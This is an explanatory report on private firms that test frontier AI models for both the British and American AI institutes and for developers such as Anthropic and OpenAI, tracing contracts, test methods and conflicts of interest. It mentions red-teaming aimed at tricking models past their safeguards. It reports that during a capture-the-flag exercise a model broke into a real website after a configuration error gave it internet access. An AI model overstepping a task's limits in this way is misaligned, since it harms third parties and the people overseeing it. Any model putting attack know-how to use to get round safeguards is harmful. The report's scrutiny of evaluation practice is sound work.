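# Private evaluation contractors that work for both governments and frontier AI developers

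## Why do governments hire outside contractors to test AI models?

Evaluation contractors are private firms and nonprofits that test AI models or build the tests. Governments hire them to learn whether a new model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. AI developers also hire them, often for similar work. A contractor that works for both may have something to lose if the developer dislikes the results it gives the government.

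Frontier developers are the few firms that build the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An AI institute is a government body that tests those models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built up its testing team from November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. It also opened as the AI Safety Institute, was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since the autumn of 2026.

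The simplest reason is that government testing bodies are small for their task. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), and in November it had no permanent director. An office on that budget is unlikely to keep chemists, virologists and professional hackers on staff for every test it might want. Even with its larger budget, the British institute does not cover the full range of threats, according to the think tank CEPA, because different risks call for different specialists.

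### What a dangerous-capability test consists of

A dangerous-capability test is meant to measure how much a model could add to a person's ability to do serious harm. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods its staff combine.

The cheapest test is a question set. Testers ask the model a long list of questions, and a second model grades the answers using a guide written by subject experts. Human experts also score answers so that the testers can calibrate the grading model. A question set covers many topics in a few days. But it poorly reflects how someone with bad intentions would use a chatbot, and the institute warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

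Human uplift studies come closer to what a government wants to know. They measure how much a model increases a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with the tools they already have. Researchers give people a harmless stand-in task, let some use the model and others only existing tools such as internet search, and compare how well they do. The results also help testers judge which scores on a question set should worry them. These studies are slow and hard to design well, so the institute does not expect to run one for every risk.

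Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker would. When the target is a model's safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests), specialists try to persuade or trick the model into bypassing them. CEPA reports that the British institute found more than a dozen such weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5, each of which could have given users help with biological weapons, in time for repairs before the release. The choice of tester matters a lot because the institute's testers usually try each scenario only once, so an unimaginative tester can easily miss a weakness.

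In a cyber exercise, the model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own with software tools. A common format is "capture the flag", where the model has to find an item that the testers hid in a target computer system. Scoring is automatic because the model either finds the flag or does not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, cautions that such exercises may measure skill at puzzles more than skill at real attacks.

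The institute tests models in tiers, and a worrying result in one tier triggers the next. Automated tests take a week or two from start to report. Full red-teaming, which may include an uplift study, takes several weeks. Much of the testing happens shortly before a company releases a model, so the institute needs specialists suddenly and only for a short time, which suits short contracts better than permanent posts.

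### From commission to report

An American test shows where in the process a contractor can join. In October 2026 Scale AI, which has public and private clients, released DualChem, a chemistry question set it built with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how the two divided the work. They worked under a joint research agreement rather than an ordinary purchase, though the stages are much the same.

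The work starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm, by what route, and at which step an AI model could help. For DualChem, Scale asked the government which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. In other projects, a contractor may write the threat model itself. This gives the contractor a large influence that is hard to see, because any route to harm that the threat model omits will never become a test question. The AI Security Institute says detailed threat models often require highly sensitive information about methods and attackers, which limits who can write them.

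Contractors also supply test questions. DualChem, for example, has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, curated by experts and checked by reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so either a legitimate or a malicious chemist might ask them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that their scores rise through familiarity with the questions and stop measuring ability. Scale therefore kept the data private. A contractor that writes a government's questions thus has information that would be useful to any developer facing the test.

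Expert graders become involved at the marking guide stage. They decide what counts as a complete answer, and their scores set the standard for the automatic grader.

Running the test takes a good deal of judgment. Testers have to draw out the model's full ability, a step they call elicitation, by rewording prompts, adding tools, training the model further or bypassing its safeguards. The AI Security Institute conceded that its own methods fell far short of what a motivated attacker could achieve. A team that makes little effort will get a reassuringly low score, and someone who sees only the score cannot tell why it is low. Scale ran DualChem on roughly 30 frontier models. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly.

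Someone must then interpret the 67% figure. The British institute wants to fix in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold, though it called this a longer-term ambition. Fenkell says the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. In practice, the contractor did some of the interpretation too. In the same article, Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, had already said that models that flagged a question as potentially risky went on to answer it in most cases, with no sign that they weighed risk against benefit.

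### Why the pool of suppliers is small

According to the Frontier Model Forum, few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Assessors need technical expertise in AI and knowledge of the field at risk, so a cyber test needs a security specialist and a weapons test needs a biologist or chemist. Government work also requires a security clearance when the threat model or the test is secret. To test an unreleased model, assessors need the developer to give them access. Firms that meet all of these conditions are rare, even though many people meet one of them.

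Developers want the same people. The Forum's members bring in outsiders to check their own results, try different methods, and provide expertise or extra staff during intensive testing. They presumably need this extra help most just before a release, when an AI institute also wants to test. Governments and developers also recruit from the same labour market. CEPA notes that the British institute hired from Google DeepMind and other leading labs, and credits those hires with helping to win the companies' trust.

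Governments can also look beyond contractors that work for AI developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their sponsorship agreements restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers' money. Governments can therefore find evaluators that have security clearance and are financially independent of developers, at least for the cyber assessments the proposal covers. Staff at these centres are probably less likely to have recent hands-on experience with unreleased models.

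### What testing is mandatory at the end of 2026

The main British and American federal testing arrangements are voluntary for developers. In Britain, AISI gets access to models through agreements. According to CEPA, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have shared models with AISI for evaluation before release, and the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments.

The US government has shifted from imposing requirements on AI developers to inviting their cooperation. President Biden's executive order on AI set the requirements, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). But in May 2026 the government announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it evaluate new models before release, under agreements that officials had renegotiated from Biden-era ones (The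 Star, *US to assess new AI models before their release*, 2026).

Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June 2026. The text, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places its duties on federal agencies and none on developers. Agencies had 60 days to do two things:

- Build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
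- Design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model in development qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.

Under Section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The testing provisions cover only cyber capability, not biological or chemical tests, and contain no rule on outside evaluators or their other clients. Thirty days leaves little time to spare, given the British estimate that a full round of red-teaming takes several weeks.

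Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) that the agencies met their deadline. As of 10 September, the White House had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A day earlier, 28 advocacy groups had asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), while accepting that some portions might need to stay secret. While the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot check whether it allows contractors to handle models, or on what terms.

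Outside evaluators appear in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and an internal team that checks those controls. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work, which is a different job from measuring what a model can do. A committee of the board should oversee all of it.

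The Accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the message to companies as "police yourselves". ABC News reported that, as of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. If the companies keep the pledge, each will need an outside evaluator, and they will probably look in the same small pool that governments hire from.

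### Three relations to a developer

A conflict of interest is an interest that could sway an evaluator's judgment, or that a reasonable outsider would expect to sway it, whether or not anyone has cheated. The AI Security Institute thinks independent tests support public confidence by removing "real or perceived" conflicts.

Payment is the obvious source of conflicts of interest. A developer can buy fewer evaluations next year, so a contractor that gets much of its income from one developer has reason to care what that developer thinks of its findings.

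An evaluator can depend on a developer for access even if the developer doesn't pay it. A nonprofit that refuses developers' fees may still need their permission to examine an unreleased model or to see how a model works inside. If the developer withdraws permission, the nonprofit can no longer do this work.

Evaluators can also be tied to developers through their staff and funding. An evaluator's employees may have worked for a developer or may hope to work for one. An investor may own part of both firms, or a donor's wealth may consist of a developer's shares. A government that asks only about a bidder's clients could miss these ties, because they need not appear in any contract between the two organisations.

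A shared contractor is an evaluation contractor that works for an AI institute and also works for a frontier developer or relies on access from one. It may also have staff, investor or donor ties to developers, but those ties alone do not make it a shared contractor. AI institutes have some of the same ties. AISI has no sales to lose, but it needs developers' consent to test unreleased models and has hired from them. A government that hires a shared contractor therefore adds to its existing dependence on developers.

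### What certification would mean

If governments agreed to ban AI models that help people build weapons or mount cyberattacks, each state would have to rely on the others' tests. Each would formally certify to the others that its own developers' models comply. The other states could seldom repeat the tests, because the questions have to stay secret and the models belong to private companies. They would have to trust the certifying state and whoever wrote the questions, ran the test and read the results.

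No such regime exists yet. In 2026, CEPA found competing efforts, including a G7 project led by Japan, the European Union's AI Act, the American classified process and a set of principles from a United Nations scientific panel. The AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, thought the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. A certificate under a ban could be narrower and confirm only that a model stays below an agreed threshold on agreed tests. States would still have to agree on the threshold, and the institute had only begun to identify such thresholds for its own use.

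## Which evaluators have worked for both governments and developers?

At least five evaluators have had a contract or agreement with the British or American AI institute and have also tested models, or built tests, for a frontier developer: Irregular, Deloitte, SecureBio, Signature Science and Faculty. The evidence comes from government procurement notices, which usually give the supplier, price and dates, and from system cards, which are developers' reports on how they tested a new model and often name outside testers. Developers mostly do not publish fees or dates, so it is easier to establish that an evaluator has had both kinds of client than that it worked for both at once.

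### Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs

Irregular tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The company, then called Pattern Labs, was among AISI's first suppliers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which contains AISI and buys on its behalf, hired it for cyber evaluation, safeguard analysis and advice. The contract started on 1 February 2024 at a price of £195,434. In April, the department moved the end date to 25 April and raised the price by half, to £293,151 (DSIT, 2024).

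No other company had a chance to bid against Pattern Labs. British rules let a buyer skip competition when, for technical reasons, only one supplier can do the work. DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024) states that Pattern Labs was the only possible supplier but does not explain the technical reasons.

The government gave the same justification for four other AISI contracts in early 2024. Trail of Bits, a security company, received £255,600 under DSIT's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024). FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, received £235,084 for biology tests in which the model uses software tools, according to DSIT (2024). Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, won the contract for biology question sets, and Signature Science, a Texan consultancy, won the one for chemistry. Together with Pattern Labs' contract, these awards were worth about £1.1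 million before extensions. If officials were right, Britain depended on five suppliers that it could not replace. But AISI was new and in a hurry, so it may also have skipped competitions to save time. When it invited bids for chemical and biological work later that year, it received between two and four each time.

AISI hired Pattern Labs again in September 2024, this time through a list of pre-approved suppliers. The contract was worth £459,875 for six months from 17 September, with an option to extend it by three months (DSIT, 2024). A Pattern Labs team would meet an AISI researcher every week and deliver new attacks on frontier models, code for defending against them, and sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse. PublicTechnology, a trade news site that quoted from the contract, reported that the targets would include the OpenAI system behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's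 Llama 2. The British government therefore paid Pattern Labs to find weaknesses in the products of OpenAI and Google, which have also hired the company.

Holmes reported in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all hired Irregular to stress-test their models. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* adds that OpenAI cited the company's evaluations in its system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. It also says that Irregular wrote a white paper with Anthropic on protecting data while a model runs, and that Google DeepMind researchers used Irregular's platform for a paper on AI cyberattacks.

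Irregular's work for AISI and OpenAI probably overlapped. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, a month after the first six months of the AISI contract ended but well within the three-month extension, and testing would have started before the release. Irregular continued to work with OpenAI after the AISI contract ended. It evaluated GPT-5, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes Irregular's tests of the model that OpenAI released in September 2026.

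Irregular still described itself as a partner of the British government when it announced $80 million of investment in September 2025, three months after the latest possible end date of its second AISI contract. The relationship may be longer than these two awards suggest. The company also reported "millions in annual revenue". Its AISI contracts were worth at most £753,026 over about a year and a half, so most of its income probably came from other clients.

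Irregular also influences tests that it does not run. It devised SOLVE, a scheme that rates the difficulty of hacking challenges from 0 to 10, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that both the British government and Anthropic use it. Anthropic used it to sort the challenges it gave Claude Opus 4 into easy, medium, hard and expert. A developer can adopt a published scoring scheme without hiring its inventor, so this use alone would not make Irregular a shared contractor. But if SOLVE rated some kind of attack as harder than it is, the government and the developer would both overestimate its difficulty.

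A fault in Irregular's testing systems has already affected several developers. In July 2026 the company told OpenAI that a configuration error had given models access to the public internet during a capture-the-flag exercise, although the models had been told they had none. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular also disclosed related incidents involving other developers' models in the same testing environment.

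### Who writes the biology and chemistry tests

Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, won AISI's two main contracts for chemical and biological evaluations. The earlier one, worth £400,000, dates from 2 July 2024 and covered a suite of automated question sets. Both contracts cover both subjects, although DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) labels the earlier one "Bio" and the later one has "Chem" in its title.

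The later contract, worth £950,000, began on 10 February 2025. Under DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), the supplier writes questions or tasks and their marking guides, provides expert scores for comparison, grades answers and supports human uplift studies. The original tender, DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), specified a twelve-month term with a possible six-month extension.

Deloitte was doing much the same work for Anthropic. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 credits Deloitte staff with writing 33 questions about biological weapons, questioning the model over three days as an attacker might, and grading an uplift trial. Anthropic compared the model's answers to the 33 questions with those of people it had tested in the summer of 2024, so Deloitte had probably written the questions by the time its earlier AISI contract began.

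The uplift trial shows how much can depend on a contractor's marking. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Deloitte marked the plans. The group without the model averaged 25% and the group with it averaged 63%, which was 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a multiple of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable. The group with the model would have reached that limit with an average of 70%.

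Deloitte's red-teamers reported substantially increased risk in parts of the route to a weapon. Anthropic, the client, judged the trial result too close to the threshold to dismiss and released the model with stricter safeguards. One cautious outcome does not show how a contractor would behave when more money was at stake, but it is evidence against the idea that a paid evaluator always reassures the client.

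It is also unclear whether the people who graded Anthropic's trial had worked on AISI's questions. Deloitte's national firms share a brand but are separate legal entities. AISI's supplier was Deloitte LLP in London, while the American government later chose Deloitte Consulting LLP in Virginia. Anthropic wrote only "Deloitte", without specifying which firm.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Signature Science worked with Deloitte to build another of Anthropic's tests, in which the model works as an agent on the many steps needed to obtain a dangerous virus, designing the workflow and laboratory protocols. SecureBio also supplied a test of whether a model can design DNA that evades screening by companies that make DNA to order, a set of questions on unusual biological engineering, and the Virology Capabilities Test. Faculty, a London AI company that had worked on safeguards for AISI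 under DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), helped build Anthropic's computational biology tasks.

Three months after Anthropic published the card, the American institute chose five suppliers for its own chemical and biological tests. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) lists Battelle, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. Three of the five had just built Anthropic's virus test together. The suppliers signed basic ordering agreements, which set terms for future purchases without promising any. The agreements had a total ceiling of $3 million and ran for a year from 18 August 2025, with up to four annual renewals. SecureBio received an order for $331,800 on 17 October, according to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*.

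Signature Science (2025) was open about its work with developers when it announced its selection. It offered the American institute the AI safety service it had launched in 2023, which included working with developers to act as malicious users. To a buyer, that experience is both a qualification and a possible conflict of interest. The company's earlier contract with AISI ran from 15 January to 10 April 2024, and its value rose from £137,900 to £148,897 (DSIT, 2024). Officials awarded that contract, which covered chemistry, without competition (DSIT, *Automated benchmarking and red line knowledge identification (Chem)*, 2024).

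Developers keep using these biology tests after the contractor has delivered them. *SecureBio*, a web summary of Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the virus tasks, the virology test and the DNA test again. SecureBio's virology test has also reached other large developers through the Frontier Model Forum, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three most common public biology benchmarks. An organisation with many developers as users has less reason to please any one of them, but a flaw in a test with so many users will mislead nearly all of them.

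The small pool of contractors also makes it harder to tell how many assessments are independent. Anthropic ran no specific tests for chemical weapons on Claude Opus 4 and relied partly on analysis by the British and American institutes. But AISI had bought chemistry questions from Signature Science and was buying chemical and biological evaluation work from Deloitte. Anthropic's outside check on chemical risk may therefore have used some material from its own biology contractors. Its arrangement for nuclear and radiological risk was more separate. The National Nuclear Security Administration, a US government agency, evaluated the models and gave Anthropic only general results and guidance.

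### The contracts side by side

The table includes only evaluators with a dated government award and named work for a developer. "Yes" means the work for the two clients clearly overlapped, and "probable" means the dates suggest an overlap but don't prove it. Where a developer published no dates for the work, the table gives the date of the system card.

| Evaluator | Government client and task | Value and dates | Developer client, task and date | Overlap? | Records |
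|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular (as Pattern Labs) | AISI: cyber evaluation, safeguards analysis, advice | £195,434, raised to £293,151; 1 February to 25 April 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind: no dated work from this period | Not shown | DSIT; Irregular |
| Irregular (as Pattern Labs) | AISI: attacks on frontier models, and defences | £459,875; 17 September 2024 to 16 June 2025, including the optional months | OpenAI: cyber tests of o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Probable | DSIT; Irregular |
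| Deloitte | AISI: chemical and biological question sets | £400,000; from 2 July 2024 | Anthropic: bioweapons questions, in use by summer 2024 | Probable | DSIT; Anthropic |
| Deloitte | AISI: tasks, marking guides, grading, support for uplift studies | £950,000; from 10 February 2025, for at least 12 months | Anthropic: red-teaming and grading for Claude Opus 4, card of May 2025 | Yes | DSIT; Anthropic |
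| Deloitte | American institute: chemical and biological tests | Share of a $3 million ceiling; from August 2025 | Anthropic: virus tasks, cards of May 2025 and 2026 | Probable | NIST; *SecureBio* |
| SecureBio | American institute: chemical and biological tests | $331,800 order; 17 October 2025 | Anthropic: virology and DNA tests, cards of May 2025 and 2026 | Probable | Federal Compass; Anthropic |
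| Signature Science | AISI: chemistry question sets | £137,900, raised to £148,897; 15 January to 10 April 2024 | Anthropic: virus tasks, card of May 2025 | Not shown | DSIT; Anthropic |
| Signature Science | American institute: chemical and biological tests | Share of a $3 million ceiling; from August 2025 | Anthropic: virus tasks, cards of May 2025 and 2026 | Probable | Signature Science; *SecureBio* |
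| Faculty | AISI: safeguards work | £298,000 to £900,000; 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 | Anthropic: computational biology tasks, card of May 2025 | Probable | DSIT; Anthropic |

The table leaves out evaluators whose only known link to a developer is a public test. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4 on LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark from FutureHouse, and on a public programming task from the nonprofit METR. Anyone can download these tests, so using them does not imply a contract.

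METR has closer ties to developers. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, on an outside assessment of how its models had behaved in a security incident. METR would count as a shared contractor if it also worked for an AI institute, whether or not OpenAI paid it. The table does not cover purchases by the European Union's AI Office or government contracts with METR, the nonprofit Apollo Research, or general contractors such as Booz Allen Hamilton. The absence of these contractors from the table is not evidence that they don't work for both governments and developers.

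The table leaves out several other AISI suppliers because procurement notices cover only their government work. RAND Europe had a £692,955 contract from January to October 2025 to study how much AI helps people with cyberattacks, according to DSIT (2025). Imperial College's consulting company won £210,281 under DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) for a laboratory trial that compared help from a model, an internet search and a human expert. Prolific, which recruits people for online research, received £220,000 in early 2024 from DSIT (2024). AISI later gave it a £5 million contract to supply participants for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 studies of AI's wider effects on people. As a recruiter, Prolific has less influence over the results than the people who write the questions or mark the answers.

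### Tests bought through intermediaries

AISI has also paid other organisations to manage its research and testing, and in these cases the public cannot see who does the work. In October 2024 it hired Smarter Society, a small London company, to run an evaluation fund. The institute wanted to "massively increase" its number of tests by buying them from outside. The contract was worth £2.3 million and lasted until 31 March 2025, according to DSIT (2025). The contract notice does not list the testers or separate the company's fee from the money it passed on.

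Rethink Priorities UK, part of a research nonprofit, won a larger contract on 1 July 2025. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives an initial value of £2.5 million and a possible total of £5 million. Eighteen organisations bid, thirteen of them small or medium-sized. An organisation can bid to manage research without being able to test a frontier model itself, so the number of bids is consistent with a small pool of evaluators. The notice has no entry on subcontracting, so an outsider cannot tell whether Rethink Priorities' own staff do the testing or it hires others.

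If an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer wrote a cyber test for Smarter Society's fund, AISI would probably know, since it would have had to accept the test. But the evaluator's name would not appear in the government's procurement notice, and nobody outside could match it to a developer's system card. Neither notice requires anyone to publish the tests or their results. AISI has good reason to keep the questions secret, but that reason does not obviously apply to the names of the people who wrote them.

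Even a notice that mentions subcontracting can omit the subcontractor's name. DSIT disclosed that Deloitte expected to subcontract 9% of its £950,000 contract, or about £85,500, for laboratory studies, but it did not name the laboratory.

### Gaps in the public record

Some British records appeared too late to be much use. DSIT published the Smarter Society notice on 9 October 2025, almost a year after the contract began and six months after it ended.

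Other contracts are hard to find. FutureHouse's notice is titled "235084", which is its price in pounds. Ginkgo's £289,800 contract is under *Automated Benchmarking and Red Line Knowledge Identification (Bio)* (2024), which lists the buyer as BEIS, a business ministry that the government broke up in 2023. BEIS is also listed as the buyer of AISI research on jailbreaking, spear-phishing and "bio data obfuscation", under the title "1054475". The copy on a commercial procurement site gives neither supplier nor value. If the title is again the price, the contract was worth a little over £1 million.

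The copy of AISI's *AI Strategic Business Partner* notice on another commercial site shows a value of £0 and no supplier. The missing name matters more than most because the institute wanted this partner to help it hire a series of evaluation developers. Some notices that look complete also contain errors. For Pattern Labs' first contract, one notice gives an award date of 15 January 2024 and an address in Delaware, while the other gives 9 February and Colorado.

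According to NIST, the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements with developers by 2026, including some of unreleased models. A list of five approved suppliers does not show which of those evaluations used a contractor, or what the contractor did. NIST also did market research to find companies that could build tests of software engineering and AI research ability, but such research does not always lead to a contract.

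The notices for Irregular's and Deloitte's AISI contracts do not name either supplier's other clients. AISI may have asked for that information privately. To find a shared contractor, a reader has to compare government notices with developers' publications, and will miss any job the developer did not make public.

### How common the overlap is

In biological testing, it seems to be common for evaluators to work for both governments and developers. Anthropic named Deloitte, SecureBio, Signature Science and Faculty as organisations that built or graded specialist biology tests, or acted as attackers, for Claude Opus 4. All four have also had a contract or agreement with the British or American institute. Three of the five suppliers on the American list had worked for Anthropic. In cyber testing, the clearest case is Irregular, which has worked for AISI and three of the largest frontier developers.

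These counts do not show what share of all evaluators work for both governments and developers, because they rely heavily on one system card from Anthropic, which may name its contractors more readily than other developers do. A documented overlap also does not show that any result was biased. Deloitte has the only contract with a clear overlap in dates, and its findings contributed to Anthropic's decision to add safeguards.

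Testers not named in the contract notices may also have worked for both governments and developers. AISI's direct contracts with Irregular, Deloitte and Signature Science came to about £2.25 million. Smarter Society's fund and the Rethink Priorities contract could together be worth £7.3 million, more than three times as much, but the notices do not name any person or company that tested a model under either.

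## How did Faculty come to work for both the British government and Anthropic?

Faculty worked for the British government first. It then built tests for Anthropic, became part of the consulting company Accenture, and in September 2026 began leading a project to evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. Accenture also buys Anthropic's products and sells services based on them. Most of these ties formed after Faculty's last known contract with AISI ended.

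### Faculty's contracts with the government

DSIT hired Faculty on 5 September 2023, two months before AISI opened, to do safety research for the taskforce that became the institute. According to DSIT's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023), the contract was worth £487,325, and officials awarded it without competition for "technical reasons", as they later did with Pattern Labs. They described the work in one line, linking it to "a unique capability Faculty have", and did not explain what the capability was.

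Much more is known about the next contract, which ran from 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025. AISI hired Faculty to study how attackers might get around the defences of closed AI systems, which people can use but not download. Faculty had to map each system's safeguards, the points where someone could attack it and the methods they might use. The notice on Contracts Finder (2024), the government's website for public contracts, describes Faculty as "a significant strategic collaborator" of AISI's safeguards team. Faculty's findings were to go directly into AISI's threat models, so the company had some influence over which attacks AISI would later consider testing.

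The notice does not name the systems. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, as are the main models of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so Faculty may well have studied Claude's defences for the government two years before agreeing to test them for Anthropic.

Contracts Finder has two notices for this work, both dated 13 November 2024 and priced at £298,630. They almost certainly describe one contract, so adding them together would count its value twice. The notices have the same award, start and end dates, tender number and company number for Faculty, and the earlier one is marked as replaced that day. The replacement has a fuller description and raises the top of the estimated price range from £600,000 to £900,000. Faculty's two known contracts, from 2023 and 2024, total £785,955.

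It is unclear whether Faculty still works for AISI. Neither contract shows any work after March 2025, but AISI has since bought much of its testing through intermediaries, so Faculty could have done later work that does not appear in the public notices. If it hasn't, the government is no longer relying on a supplier that Anthropic pays, though the government may still be using threat models that Faculty helped to write, and Faculty's staff still know what they learned about AISI's thinking.

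### How Accenture came into it

Faculty's earliest known work for Anthropic is the set of computational biology tasks in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published the card less than two months after the AISI contract ended, so Faculty, then still an independent company, had probably been working for both clients during the winter.

Accenture was building a much larger relationship with Anthropic. It had already joined Anthropic and Amazon Web Services in a project to train more than 1,400 Accenture engineers as specialists in Anthropic's models, according to Anthropic. On 9 December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic signed a new partnership. Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, including engineers who work inside clients' organisations. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers would also get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming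 tool, in what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "our largest ever deployment".

The partnership also made Accenture a seller of Anthropic's technology. The companies created an Accenture Anthropic Business Group with its own sales strategy, and agreed to invest together in a centre for designing new products. They planned products for closely regulated customers, including governments. Anthropic gave the example of AI agents that help citizens navigate public services. Accenture confirmed to TechCrunch that the deal is for three years (*Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*), but neither company disclosed the price.

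Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

In January 2026 Accenture, one of Anthropic's largest customers, announced that it would buy Faculty, a former AISI supplier that had also built tests for Anthropic. The purchase gave Faculty another connection to Anthropic without requiring Faculty to sign a new contract.

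### The embedded evaluation agreement

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would evaluate its models, with Faculty leading the work. Amodei had recently promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this should allow evaluators to watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release, talk to staff, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.

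Faculty's team will red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developer intends. The safeguards work resembles what Faculty did for AISI in 2024, but the client is now the company whose safeguards Faculty will test.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) called this a commitment, which is slightly stronger than Anthropic's own wording. Anthropic's share may not all go to Accenture, since building capacity could involve other costs. A $1 billion investment would average $200 million a year, twenty times the annual budget of the American institute. The full $1 billion is roughly a thousand times what Faculty is known to have earned from its two British contracts. If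 Faculty had to choose between a future AISI contract and its position at Anthropic, it would have a much stronger financial incentive to choose Anthropic.

The billion that Accenture itself is spending on evaluation staff and tools gives it a further interest in selling evaluations to other developers, who will be watching how it treats its first client. Investors seem to have liked the prospect. Reuters reported that Accenture's shares rose 7% in after-hours trading.

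Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. It would prefer funding from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source exists yet, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic also conceded that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings, and that many details of the work were still undecided.

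### Four interests in one group

Accenture now has four reasons to care how an evaluation of Claude turns out, and they do not all favour the same result.

Faculty's work for governments gives it reason to be strict. It has sold AISI its skill at finding weaknesses in AI systems, and missing a serious one would make it harder to win such work again. Accenture also helps governments adopt AI and would not want to install a system that later caused a scandal.

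Anthropic pays Faculty for evaluations, which gives Faculty the usual reason to keep its client content. The Accenture group could afford to lose the work, since even $200 million a year would be a small part of its income. But Faculty itself is a far smaller business, and the managers and staff who write the reports may have built their careers around this one client.

As a customer, Accenture could favor either stricter or more lenient evaluations. Its developers use Claude Code every day, so it has good reason to want to know about the product's faults. But it has also trained its staff and arranged its work around Claude Code, and its engineers would be affected if an evaluation led Anthropic to delay a model or restrict what it can do.

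Accenture's interest in selling Anthropic's products is probably the most troublesome. Accenture offers its clients "full-scale deployment with less risk" through its team of Claude experts, and it launched a cybersecurity platform, Cyber.AI, with Anthropic. Both would be harder to sell if Faculty publicly found that Claude was unsafe. If Faculty found that a new model could carry out serious cyberattacks, Anthropic might limit the model's cyber abilities, which could make a security product that relied on them less useful. Accenture would then lose money even if Anthropic welcomed the finding and paid Faculty in full.

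The timing could make this worse. The commercial partnership of December 2025 lasts three years, while the investment in evaluation covers five years from September 2026. If both run their full course, Accenture and Anthropic will have to renegotiate the partnership around the end of 2028, while Faculty's evaluators are still inside Anthropic. Even without a threat from Anthropic, Accenture's executives could see a connection between the evaluations and the renegotiation.

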